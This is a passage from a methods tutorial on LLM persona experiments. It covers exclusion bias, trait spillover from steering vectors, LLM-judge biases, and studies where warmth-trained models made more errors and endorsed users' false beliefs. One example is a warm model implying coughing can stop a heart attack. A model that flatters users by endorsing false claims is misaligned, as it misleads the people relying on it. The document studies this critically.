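Discarding the answers that failed the check created a difference of 27 percentage points where there had been none. Random assignment made the two sets of conversations comparable, but discarding some of them afterwards undid this. The problem would remain even if both chatbots had the same failure rate. If only 55 of the blunt chatbot's other answers had passed, both chatbots would have 60 answers left, but the rates would still be 33% and 8%.

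The bias can also run in the opposite direction, and it can occur even if no judge sees the outcome. An agreeable persona may stay agreeable in casual conversations but not in arguments about facts. Excluding the conversations where it stopped being agreeable would leave the agreeable chatbot with easier conversations than the blunt one.

The main analysis should compare all runs by assigned condition. This estimates the effect of giving the prompt, whether or not it induces the trait. If many runs fail, the researcher should improve the induction in a pilot and then rerun the whole experiment. Researchers can filter the examples used to build a steering vector, because this happens before the experiment and helps define the induction. They can also exclude a question they identified as faulty before the experiment, as long as they remove it from every condition.

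Technical failures need the same care. Tosato and colleagues discarded a whole questionnaire run if a single answer was invalid. If one persona refuses questions or breaks the answer format more often, this rule removes more of its runs, and probably not a random selection of them. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues lost 0.77% of their runs in one experiment and 2.14% in the other, mostly to connection problems and unreadable output. Losses that small can do little damage. For an outcome between 0 and 1, losing 2% of a condition's runs can shift its average by at most two percentage points, even if every lost run would have had the most extreme result. If 40% are missing, the shift could be as large as 40 points, and researchers can't tell from the remaining runs how large it was.

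## Checking whether other traits changed with it

A prompt designed to change a model's agreeableness can pass every check on that trait and also make the model more careful, more cheerful or fonder of bright colours. Any of these side effects could confound the experiment, so researchers also need to measure the traits they meant to leave unchanged.

### The target-by-measured table

The basic tool is a table with a row for each trait the researchers targeted and a column for each trait they measured. The diagonal contains the intended effects. The other cells contain *spillover*, which papers also call bleed, drift or crosstalk.

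Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) filled in such tables in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* for two models of about eight billion parameters, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Mistral. They built a steering vector for each Big Five trait and steered each model toward the high pole, then equally hard toward the low pole. The steered models answered interview questions based on the Big Five Inventory, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. Each cell below is the average rating under high steering minus the average under low steering, so no value can exceed 4. The table shows the Llama results after soft whitening, an adjustment to the vectors that the next part explains.

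| Targeted trait | Openness | Conscien­tiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.80** | 1.90 | 2.90 | 2.70 | −3.00 | 1.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.44 | **3.11** | −1.22 | 2.44 | −2.00 | 0.78 |
| Extraversion | 2.00 | −0.38 | **2.75** | 1.50 | −2.75 | 1.00 |
| Agreeableness | 3.11 | 2.56 | 2.67 | **3.67** | −3.22 | 0.88 |
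| Neuroticism | −1.50 | −2.50 | −1.63 | −3.13 | **3.25** | 0.96 |

The last column compares the worst side effect with the intended effect:

spillover ratio = largest absolute change in another trait / absolute change in the target trait

The openness vector lowered neuroticism by 3.00 and raised openness by 2.80, a ratio of 1.07, so it could just as well be called a calmness vector. The agreeableness vector raised openness by 3.11, more than the openness vector did.

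The ratio is unstable when the target trait barely moves. In the Mistral model, one version of the neuroticism vector changed neuroticism by −0.13 and extraversion by −1.13, a ratio of almost 9. That mostly shows that the induction failed, so researchers should check the target trait first. The ratio also tends to be too high when the measurements are noisy, because it uses the largest of four numbers. If the true spillover were zero and each cell had an independent standard error of 0.3, the largest of the four would still average about 0.44. Judging by the decimals in the published tables, most cells average only eight to ten answers, so small differences between them mean little.

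Finally, the ratio counts only the worst side effect. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include them all by subtracting the average absolute change in the other traits from the change in the target. For the openness row above, this gives 2.80 − 2.63, or about 0.18. They compared trait prompts with steering vectors on two models, first with a questionnaire and then with open-ended text that GPT-4o-mini rated.

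| Model | Measure | Prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Questionnaire | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-ended text | −0.52 | −0.87 |
| Qwen3 30B | Questionnaire | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | Open-ended text | 0.26 | −0.93 |

A negative score means the other traits moved more, on average, than the target did. A researcher who checked for spillover only with a questionnaire would have seen positive scores throughout and missed the problem.

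### Is the spillover in the model or in the judge?

In the openness row, all the traits that people usually consider desirable went up, and neuroticism went down. This is suspicious because a judge could produce the same pattern by giving a pleasant answer good marks for everything, as people may do when they rate their friends. Bhandari and colleagues used one LLM judge and no human raters, so their tables can't distinguish a change in the model from a halo effect in the ratings.

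Researchers can test the judge by writing pairs of answers that differ in only one trait, such as a friendly reply from someone organised and an equally friendly reply from someone who keeps losing things. If the judge rates the organised writer as more agreeable, some of the spillover in the table comes from the judge. Asking for each trait in a separate call may also help, because the first rating can't then influence the other four. The model's behaviour on a task is better evidence than the judge's ratings. To see whether an agreeableness prompt also changed conscientiousness, for example, a researcher can give the model a long list of figures to check and count the errors it misses.

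Other results suggest that spillover can be small. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept a vector for being outgoing at a fixed strength and raised a compassion vector from zero to its highest strength. Agreeableness rose from 91.0 to 98.4 on a 100-point scale, while extraversion rose by 1.1 points. In another test, a vector for nervousness raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. Their LLM judge's ratings correlated at 0.91, on average, with those of three human experts.

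However, these tests used selected pairs of traits, and agreeableness had little room to rise. The vectors for calm and dependable had a cosine of 0.75, so they would have been a harder case. Feng, Zhao and colleagues built their vectors from the model's own answers to contrasting prompts, whereas Bhandari and colleagues used an existing set of dialogues labelled by trait. A low ratio for one vector therefore doesn't justify skipping the table for another.

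The data in *PERSONA* also allow a rough estimate of how much a side effect matters. Harmful prompts succeeded 25.3% of the time against the unsteered model, 21.1% with the nervousness vector and 29.1% with the carelessness vector. At the same steering strength, the nervousness vector also raised carelessness by 7.7 points, compared with 81.0 for the carelessness vector. If the effect on safety is proportional, this spillover added about 0.4 percentage points to the success rate (the carelessness vector's 3.8-point increase × 7.7/81.0). Without it, the nervousness vector would have lowered the success rate by about 4.6 points instead of 4.2, which doesn't change the conclusion, although a spillover ratio near 1 could reverse it.

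### Why independent vectors still spill over

Traits may change together because their vectors overlap. If the openness vector points partly in the same direction as the extraversion vector, adding one also adds some of the other. Researchers can remove this overlap by *orthogonalising* the vectors, which means adjusting them so that they are all at right angles to each other.

Bhandari and colleagues tried five ways of doing this. Soft whitening adjusts all the vectors at once:

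D′ = ((1 − γ)G + γI)^(−1/2) D

D contains the five vectors, one per row, G is the matrix of cosines between them, I is the identity matrix, and γ controls how gentle the adjustment is. When γ is zero, the new vectors are exactly at right angles to each other. A larger γ is supposed to leave some of the overlap, but here even the soft version reduced every cosine to almost zero. The openness row in the table therefore comes from vectors that were already almost at right angles.

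The strictest method, hard orthonormalisation, did little better. For Llama, it reduced the spillover ratio for openness from 1.13 to 1.03. The ratio for extraversion fell most, from 1.03 to 0.83, while the ratio for agreeableness hardly changed. Adjusting the vectors one after another was worse because it reversed two of them, so steering toward high conscientiousness lowered it by 3.00 points.

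Fluency also fell. For openness, it went from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. The original scores came from an earlier paper by the same group, so part of the drop could reflect other differences between the experiments. Bhandari and colleagues think orthogonalisation removed something the traits share that the model needs to write fluently.

Adding one trait's vector can change another trait even when the two traits' vectors are at right angles. Suppose that a model's activations consist of two numbers, a and b. Its openness score is a and its conscientiousness score is a + b. A researcher finds the vector (1, 0) for openness and (0, 1) for conscientiousness, which are at right angles. Adding the conscientiousness vector changes only conscientiousness, but adding the openness vector raises both scores by 1, because both depend on a. The vector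 (1, −1) would raise openness alone, but it is not at right angles to the conscientiousness vector.

More generally, suppose that gₖ is the function by which the later layers turn the activations h into behaviour that expresses trait k. A small push α along a vector v changes that behaviour by about

α ∇gₖ(h) · v

where ∇gₖ(h) is the direction in which the behaviour is most sensitive to the activations. To avoid spillover, v has to be at right angles to this direction. Orthogonalisation instead puts v at right angles to the other traits' steering vectors, which researchers obtained by averaging examples and which may point somewhere else. With larger pushes, the sensitive direction itself can change along the way.

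Some of the overlap is also in the behaviour itself, so changing the vectors cannot remove it. For example, a model that answers a question about weekends with an enthusiastic plan to join a street theatre group shows both openness and extraversion.

Researchers can instead choose vectors by their measured effects. In the table, the openness vector lowers neuroticism by 3.00 and the neuroticism vector raises it by 3.25. If effects add, combining the openness vector with 0.92 of the neuroticism vector should leave neuroticism unchanged. Conscientiousness would fall by about 0.4 and agreeableness by about 0.2, while openness and extraversion would each rise by 1.4. This would largely remove three of the four side effects but would also halve the intended increase in openness. In one test by Feng, Zhao and colleagues, two vectors together increased carelessness by the sum of their separate increases.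 Effects may not add for stronger vectors or near the ends of a scale, so researchers would have to measure the combined vector's effects from scratch.

Another approach is to train each vector on activations that earlier vectors have shifted. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report nearly independent control of the Big Five with this method. Their main demonstration used one profile (high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism) and answers of at most 20 tokens. Testing many profiles and longer answers would make the result more convincing.

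### Personas with no preference

Prompts also cause spillover, even when they include an explicit instruction to ignore another attribute. Ren and colleagues studied this in much more detail with simpler choices, and found that their simulated investors chose differently depending on the colour of a brochure.

In one example, a user has two phone cases, identical except that one is vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. The prompt describes the user as either risk-seeking or risk-averse, and the model picks a case. Ren and colleagues compared three versions of the prompt:

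- **Unstated:** the prompt mentions only the attitude to risk.
- **Directional:** it adds a colour preference, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes."
- **Neutral:** it adds that "The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation."

They measured how much the colour choice depended on the attitude to risk with the *total variation distance* between the two sets of choice probabilities:

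TV = ½ Σₖ |p(k | risk-seeking) − p(k | risk-averse)|

With two options, total variation distance (TV) is the difference in the probability of choosing either one. If the risk-seeking user picks tangerine 80% of the time and the risk-averse user 55%, TV is 0.25. Ren and colleagues counted a TV above 0.15 as a shift. They calculated TV separately for each order and labelling of the options before averaging, so that opposite shifts couldn't cancel out.

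A model that always picks tangerine, whatever the persona's attitude to risk, has a TV of zero and passes. A neutral user doesn't have to choose each option half the time. A model that ignores the persona would also pass, so the researchers gave the model separate choices about risk, such as whether to manage a sales region with variable or stable sales. A good prompt should change those choices but not the colour choice.

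The main test used 477 "worlds", each combining a question with an artificial rule for how a user's attributes determine the choice. Under these rules, the targeted attribute has no effect on the other choice, so any shift in that choice is an error. Half the attribute pairs concerned risk and colour, and the rest patience and a preference for audible feedback from devices. But the worlds used only 40 question texts, and the researchers had also used nearly all of these to select the prompts. They therefore added 160 new questions, some about other pairs of attributes.

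| Non-target preference in the prompt | Worlds that shifted, by model | New questions that shifted, by model |
|---|---|---|
| A definite preference | 0–3.6% | at most 1 of 320 comparisons |
| No preference | 37.7–76.3% | 51–81% |

Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*. When the choice shifted under both the unstated and neutral prompts, it almost always shifted in the same direction (in 1,237 of 1,240 cases for the worlds). The models seem to associate risk-seeking people with vivid colours, and stating neutrality doesn't remove the association.

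The models may only have been matching intensity with intensity, since taking risks and liking tangerine both sound bold. To test this, the researchers used red and blue options of equal saturation. Two of the five models then showed almost no shifts, but two others still shifted on more than four fifths of the questions. Choices between horizontal and vertical layouts, which also don't differ in intensity, shifted with patience in most cases.

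The effect isn't confined to small open models. When the prompt left style preferences unstated, a risk-seeking persona moved eight models, including GPT-5.5, toward bolder choices of things such as wallpapers and ringtones. The average shift was 43 percentage points, but it was probably larger because the comparison persona was explicitly cautious. A control with unrelated traits helps rule out that any persona would have done this. On a seven-point scale, two of the models gave ratings outside the middle three points 99% of the time for the risk-seeking persona, but only 12% of the time for personas that were punctual or attentive to detail. Researchers can easily add such a control to most experiments.

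### Why saying "no preference" fails

The models understood the neutral statement. In 515 of 800 tests with the new questions, they reported the stated preferences with at least 90% accuracy but still shifted their choices. They also identified the more volatile investment fund 99% of the time, so they hadn't confused the colours of the funds' brochures with risk. Their choices still differed greatly between the two colour arrangements when the funds had equal expected returns, and even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the colours.

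Ren and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. One possibility was that the risk description changed how the model represented the neutral statement while reading the prompt. Blocking that route raised the average TV from 0.33 to 0.40 instead of lowering it. Another possibility was that the model used the risk description later, when comparing the options. Blocking this route reduced TV by 72% to 88%, and the models still reported the neutral preference almost perfectly.

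However, the model also relies on this route for choices that really are about risk. Blocking it in the 20% of attention heads that contributed most (heads are the parallel units that carry out attention) reduced the average TV to 0.10, but also cut the risk persona's intended effect by roughly half. Blocking it in all heads removed 97% of the intended effect.

Another set of interventions explains why a definite preference works so much better than a neutral statement. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and attention values are the information it receives from those tokens. The researchers replaced the weights or the values for the neutral statement with those for a definite preference. Replacing the weights had small and inconsistent effects, while replacing the values reduced TV by 87% to 99%. So the model still draws on the risk description when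 the prompt says that the user likes muted colours, but this preference outweighs the effect of risk by pushing the model toward pewter, whereas a neutral statement doesn't push it either way.

This also suggests why rewriting the prompt didn't help. Ren and colleagues tried paraphrasing the neutral statement, limiting the risk description to decisions about risk, and forbidding the model to infer other preferences. None of these consistently removed the shifts. With detailed backstories, 41% to 71% of the worlds still shifted. Offering "indifferent" as an answer left the shifts large, except in one model, where it removed most of the risk persona's effect. An instruction that limited the risk description and told the model to assume ordinary tastes in everything else did work on most tasks, but "ordinary" favours the plain option, so the instruction still specifies a definite preference.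 Over ten turns of conversation, it met the researchers' standard throughout in only three of eight models.

### Traits go together in people too

Some of this spillover may be realistic. Sensation-seeking people differ from others in their taste in music, and agreeable people may be more conscientious on average. A character that changed only in agreeableness might be less like a person.

Ren and colleagues avoid this objection in their main test because the prompt states that the user has no colour preference, even if risk-takers in general do. Most prompts don't specify the other traits, so the objection has some merit in those cases. But if spillover is realistic, it should resemble the relations between traits in people.

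*The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) compared the two using HEXACO, which describes personality with six traits: emotionality, honesty-humility, and versions of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The researchers prompted three models with combinations of high, low and unspecified traits, and each model filled in a 100-item questionnaire as each character. Because the prompts set the traits independently, correlations between the scores must come mainly from spillover or from overlap between the questionnaire's scales.

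Six traits form 15 pairs, so each model has 15 correlations to compare with the human ones. The model and human values correlated at 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two groups of people agreed at 0.56, which is a low ceiling for the models, probably in part because each group had only 100 people. By this measure, spillover looks fairly human in DeepSeek but not in Llama.

This comparison doesn't show how strongly one trait moves with another, so Feng, Fang and Evans also calculated

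coupling = change in the other trait / change in the target trait

with both changes in human standard deviations. They compared the result with the corresponding regression slope among 25,914 people. Prompts for low levels of a trait produced a broadly human pattern in all three models, with cosines of about 0.55 between the models' couplings and the human slopes. With prompts for high levels, the cosines fell to −0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, about zero for Llama and −0.11 for DeepSeek. The average error roughly doubled in GPT-4o-mini, from 0.34 to 0.69, but rose only from 0.30 to 0.37 in DeepSeek. Human correlations therefore don't excuse the spillover from raising a trait, which is what most experiments do. The study used only 15 questionnaires per condition and short prompts, so richer descriptions might do better.

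Training on human answers can bring a model closer. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, trained small additions to two models on the questionnaire responses of 15,775 people. The additions take five numbers, one for each Big Five trait, in place of a written persona. The researchers then tested whether the simulated people's answers to new items fell into the same five groups as human answers do. *Factor analysis* finds such groups and gives each item a loading, which shows how closely it belongs to each one. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares two sets of loadings, λ and μ:

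φ = Σ λⱼμⱼ / √(Σ λⱼ² · Σ μⱼ²)

A value of 1 means that the loadings have the same pattern, and researchers conventionally call 0.85 fair similarity. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, persona prompts reached 0.46 to 0.50, and the trained version reached about 0.85. Comparing two halves of the human sample gave 0.99. The model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what prompts can do in larger models.

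Milano and Marocco drew the trait numbers from the human distribution, so they built the correlations between traits into the simulated population. A better test is whether the simulated people also show relations that nobody put in. The researchers gave them questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, and compared the correlations with published human results. They agreed at 0.87 on average, but a crude rule that linked every good quality to high scores on four traits and low neuroticism reached 0.82. Even after training on human data, good qualities were too strongly correlated in the simulated people. For example, the correlation between grit and openness was 0.39 among them, compared with 0.06 in humans.

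### A realistic person or an isolated cause

How much spillover into other traits is acceptable depends on the purpose of the experiment. Suppose that people who are one standard deviation more agreeable are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations more conscientious (an invented figure), and that a prompt raises a model's agreeableness by 2 standard deviations and its conscientiousness by 0.6. This spillover is useful to a company that wants to know how agreeable customers would respond to a new product, because it makes the simulated customers more like real ones. But for a researcher who wants to know whether agreeableness causes sycophancy, the rise in conscientiousness is a confound, however realistic, because it could also affect sycophancy.

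The company should compare each off-diagonal cell with the human slope multiplied by the change in the target, which here is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A conscientiousness score that didn't move would count against the prompt. The researcher should instead compare the cells with zero, except for qualities that are part of agreeableness, such as trust and compassion. It's best to list these qualities before looking at the results, because afterwards it would be easy to decide that every side effect was part of the trait.

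Correlations between human traits also describe differences between people, not what would happen if one person changed. Agreeable people might be more conscientious because both traits increase with age. Making someone more agreeable would then not change their conscientiousness, and a model that raised both would match the correlation but simulate the change incorrectly. Feng, Fang and Evans likewise treat their comparison as a test of structure, not of causal effects.

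### Stating the other attributes

To isolate one cause, the most direct remedy is *covariate specification*, writing the other relevant attributes into the prompt and keeping them the same in every condition. Gui and Toubia propose this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, as do Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues use X for the attributes the model is free to fill in and L for those the prompt fixes, so covariate specification moves attributes from X to L. If L contained everything that affects the outcome, and the model followed it, the treatment could no longer change who the simulated person is.

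In the results on neutrality, this usually works for a definite value, such as a liking for muted colours, but often fails for "no preference". "Average conscientiousness" may well fail for the same reason, although Ren and colleagues didn't test it. A concrete description is probably safer, such as a character who pays bills on time but keeps an untidy desk.

If the experiment needs people who are indifferent to colour, a possible workaround is to give half the characters a preference for vivid colours and the other half a preference for muted ones, in both risk conditions. The preferences then balance out across the group, and each character has one that the model can follow. A balanced group isn't the same as a group of indifferent people, so this makes sense only when colour is a nuisance variable and not part of the research question.

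Specifying other attributes can also weaken the intended effect. When Ren and colleagues stated a preference for muted colours or quiet devices, the target persona's effect on the choices it was meant to influence fell to 94% of its original size on average, and to 82% in one model. Setting all five traits at once similarly weakened the intended effect in Serapio-García and colleagues' experiments. Mentioning an attribute can also make the model give it more weight than a person would, as with the competitors' prices in Gui and Toubia's example.

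No prompt can list everything about a person, so researchers must choose the attributes most likely to affect the outcome. For sycophancy, these might include how much the character knows about the subject and how much they defer to authority. Researchers should give each attribute a specific value that stays the same in the agreeable and disagreeable versions of a character but varies across characters. They should then fill in the target-by-measured table again using the complete prompts, with columns for both these attributes and the Big Five.

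Varying an attribute across characters also helps to show whether it matters. Suppose the table confirms that expertise stayed fixed when agreeableness changed, and agreeableness raises endorsement of false claims by 18 percentage points among characters described as experts and by 21 among those described as novices. Differences in expertise then can't explain the effect. If the effect had been 2 points among experts and 37 among novices, the average would be the same, but the researcher would have learned that agreeableness matters mainly when the character has little knowledge to check the user's claim against.

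## Separating the trait from length, tone and loss of quality

Two characters can match on expertise and every Big Five trait except agreeableness and still write very differently. The more agreeable one may give longer or friendlier answers, refuse fewer questions, or become incoherent if the steering vector is strong. Each of these changes can affect its sycophancy or accuracy score even if it is no more inclined to give way.

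### How surface changes can look like a trait

A longer answer contains more statements, so it has more chances to include the right one. If a grader accepts any answer that mentions Canberra, a model can get the point by listing three possible capitals of Australia. Length can also sway an LLM judge, but the size of the effect varies across recent tests. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave judges pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other. Three judges preferred the longer version, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can also read images and found that some strongly favoured a wordier answer with the same meaning. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges had length-bias scores below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a common set of chat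 questions, but that result comes from a single scoring rubric and may not hold for others.

Researchers need to test the judge they plan to use. They can pad 50 answers without adding information, have the judge score both versions, and see whether the scores change. They need to test formatting the same way. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both LLM and human judges.

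A judge can mistake a friendly tone for agreement. "I can see why you'd think that, and lots of people do, but the Earth is round" is a correction, but a judge might score it as partial agreement because the first half is accommodating. To test for this, researchers can write four replies to each false claim: a friendly correction, a curt correction, a friendly endorsement and a curt endorsement. A good judge of sycophancy gives both corrections the same score.

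Incoherence can push a result in either direction, depending on how the researcher counts. Suppose a model endorses 20 of 100 false claims and corrects the other 80, and heavy steering then turns a quarter of each kind of answer into nonsense. It now endorses 15 claims, corrects 60 and does neither for 25. The model looks less sycophantic if the researcher counts endorsements, which have fallen from 20% to 15%, but more sycophantic if the researcher counts failures to correct, which have doubled from 20% to 40%. Reporting all three categories reveals this problem, and steering with a random vector of the same strength shows how much nonsense any disturbance of that size would cause.

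Dropping refusals from the sample can bias a comparison between personas. Bas and Novak, for example, treated refusals as missing scores when they compared steering with prompting. If an agreeable persona attempts difficult questions that a blunt one declines, dropping the refusals means the agreeable persona is scored on a harder set of questions.

### Tone in ratings of personality

Tone can also distort the manipulation check. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) varied three parts of a prompt independently. The personality instruction set one Big Five trait high or set none. The role was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer. The style instruction was emotional, rational or absent. For each of the 54 combinations, GPT-5.2 produced 20 ten-turn dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese (1,080 per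 language), and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the speaker's personality.

For each trait, the researchers estimated how much of the variation in the ratings each part of the prompt explained:

ω² = (SS_factor − df × MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

SS_factor is the variation between the conditions of one factor, SS_total is all the variation, df is the number of conditions in that factor minus one, and MS_error measures how much dialogues from the same prompt differ by chance. The English results were as follows.

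| Rated trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

An instruction about style explained more than three times as much of the variation in agreeableness ratings as the instruction to be agreeable. The emotional style raised agreeableness ratings and the rational style raised conscientiousness ratings, even when the prompt named no trait. A high agreeableness rating is therefore weak evidence that a prompt did more than change the tone.

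The design favoured style, because the style instructions asked for opposite styles while the trait instructions only went from unspecified to high. The ratings also all came from LLMs. When OpenAI's o3-mini rated the same dialogues, its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness, so part of the style effect on agreeableness may depend on which model does the rating.

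Steering has a similar weakness, because some surface styles are very easy to steer. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles in two models of seven and eight billion parameters. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone and informal tone were among the ten most steerable styles in both models. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least steerable. The study did not compare styles with personality traits. Bas and Novak did, and in their tests of steering strength, style cues and stock characters such as pirates reached higher peak scores than personality traits. Results varied a lot between individual styles, though. Double spacing worked well, but steering toward capital letters often left the model below its baseline.

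If researchers tune a vector by choosing the layer and strength that maximise a judge's rating of agreeableness, and that rating responds to tone, they may end up with a vector that mainly changes tone, like the warmth vector that made a model sound kinder without making it more helpful. Matching the tone of two conditions in a pilot may not solve this, because Subbiah and colleagues found that many vectors tuned on short questions had a quite different effect when the model summarised documents or wrote emails.

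### Training models to be warm

The most prominent experiment on a persona's side effects had to deal with all of these confounds. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) defined warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, by signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. Under this definition, warmth depends on how the text comes across.

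The researchers took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, containing 3,667 responses, and balanced them across six types of request. GPT-4o rewrote each response in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They checked 50 of the rewrites by hand. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of all the rewrites could contain altered facts.

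To measure warmth, they used a metric called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, an old and small language model, to compare how likely a text is after a phrase suggesting closeness and after one suggesting distance:

warmth = log P(text | "My friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

The metric averages over several such relationships, including mentors on one side and examiners on the other. Its developers had validated it against human judgements, but *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that it agreed with people about which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Empathy is only one part of warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues separately confirmed that human raters found the fine-tuned models' answers warmer. So the induction probably worked, but the metric is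 a doubtful measure of how much warmer each model became.

The researchers measured accuracy on questions with known answers, using 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), plus 125 about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers. Errors rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points in a regression that controlled for the model and the question set, and by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which fits the worst conditions but not the average.

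Some of the errors are hard to separate from the tone. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary (2026), a warm model was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack and replied that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". A reader could take this as friendly chat, but it also endorses a dangerous myth.

When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the same analysis, the gap was 7.6 points when users stated no belief, so only the remaining 3.4 points reflect an increase in sycophancy. Subtracting the 7.6 points helps control for loss of quality, because a model that has become worse at medicine makes many of the same extra errors whether or not the user suggests an answer, and those errors cancel out.

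### Testing the rival explanations

The researchers ran four follow-up analyses. To check for general damage, they tested the original and warm models on MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Most scores barely changed. Llama 8B was the clear exception, losing 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o also lost 2.1 points on MMLU, and the 95% intervals for its two scores didn't overlap. But Llama 8B's accuracy on the main questions changed less than any other model's when the message contained no emotion or false belief, which makes it less likely that general damage caused the errors. However, MMLU answers are single letters, while the main questions called for free text, so MMLU could miss damage that affects only longer answers.

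The AdvBench results also leave the question of refusals open. The main analysis excluded refusals, except on the disinformation questions, where a refusal counted as correct. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that the original Llama 70B refused 633 of about 14,000 MedQA prompts and the warm version only 50. If the refused questions were hard ones, the warm model faced a slightly harder test. Counting every refusal as an error gives a rough upper limit on this effect. If the original model's error rate was 35%, the highest in the reported range, it would rise by about 2.9 points and the warm model's by about 0.2. The gap on MedQA would therefore shrink by up to 2.7 points, which is enough to matter but too little to explain the average increase of 8.6 points on that test.

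The refusal counts may depend on tone. The researchers found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and "I am unable". A sympathetic "I can't imagine how hard this is for you" would count as a refusal, so a warm model could lose good answers. This might explain why the warm Mistral model had 147 apparent refusals on TriviaQA and the original had only 14.

The second analysis concerned length. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and original answers 877, a difference of 143. Longer answers were more accurate, with 0.32 points fewer errors per 100 characters. Length should therefore account for about

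1.43 × 0.32 = 0.46 points

of the increase in errors. When the researchers added length to the regression, the estimated effect of warmth fell from 7.43 to 6.99, a drop of 0.44, which agrees with this calculation apart from rounding. For length to explain the whole effect, each 100 characters would have to prevent 5.2 points of errors, about 16 times the estimate. The grading also favoured longer answers, because the judge's instructions were to mark an answer correct if any part of it matched the right answer. That could account for some of the apparent benefit of length.

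In the third analysis, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on a "cold" version of the same conversations. The table uses figures from Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint to compare the four open models' change in accuracy, in percentage points, on user messages that contained no emotion or false belief.

| Model | Warm fine-tuning | Cold fine-tuning | Warm system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
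| Llama 8B | −0.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Mistral Small | −15.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 32B | −9.7 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Llama 70B | −4.8 | +7.1 | +4.4 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4.1 points after warm fine-tuning but stayed close to its original level after cold fine-tuning. Across all the models and conditions tested, cold models made fewer errors than warm ones. This is strong evidence that neither the content of the conversations nor fine-tuning itself inevitably causes the errors. However, Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold training data may differ in more than warmth, and the rewriting instructions confirm this. The cold prompt called for concise, direct answers and kept bullet points, while the warm prompt called for informal language and discouraged new formatting. The warm prompt also called for "validating their feelings", which is uncomfortably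 close to validating people's beliefs, one of the outcomes.

The last follow-up induced warmth with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning, and the losses were smaller and less consistent. In Llama 70B, the prompt raised accuracy on the unmodified questions by 4.4 points, although fine-tuning had lowered it by 4.8. If warmth itself reduced accuracy, both methods should have lowered it, unless the prompt also helped in some other way. A detailed prompt might, for example, lead the model to reason more carefully. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a detailed warm prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K to 64.6%, from 39.0% with a minimal prompt. The same detailed prompt halved the model's score on a test of medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%.

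The prompt results do support the narrower claim about sycophancy. Adding a user's false belief to the question reduced Llama 70B's accuracy by 6.4 points without the warm prompt and by 10.4 points with it. For Qwen, the reductions were 3.8 and 9.0 points. So the warm prompt made both models more susceptible to users' false beliefs, even though it made one of them more accurate when users stated no belief.

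### The missing neutral model

The cold models can't show how much of the damage came from warmth, because coldness may have an effect of its own. Let F be the effect of fine-tuning on these conversations in a neutral style, W the additional effect of warmth and K the additional effect of coldness. Then

warm − original = F + W

cold − original = F + K

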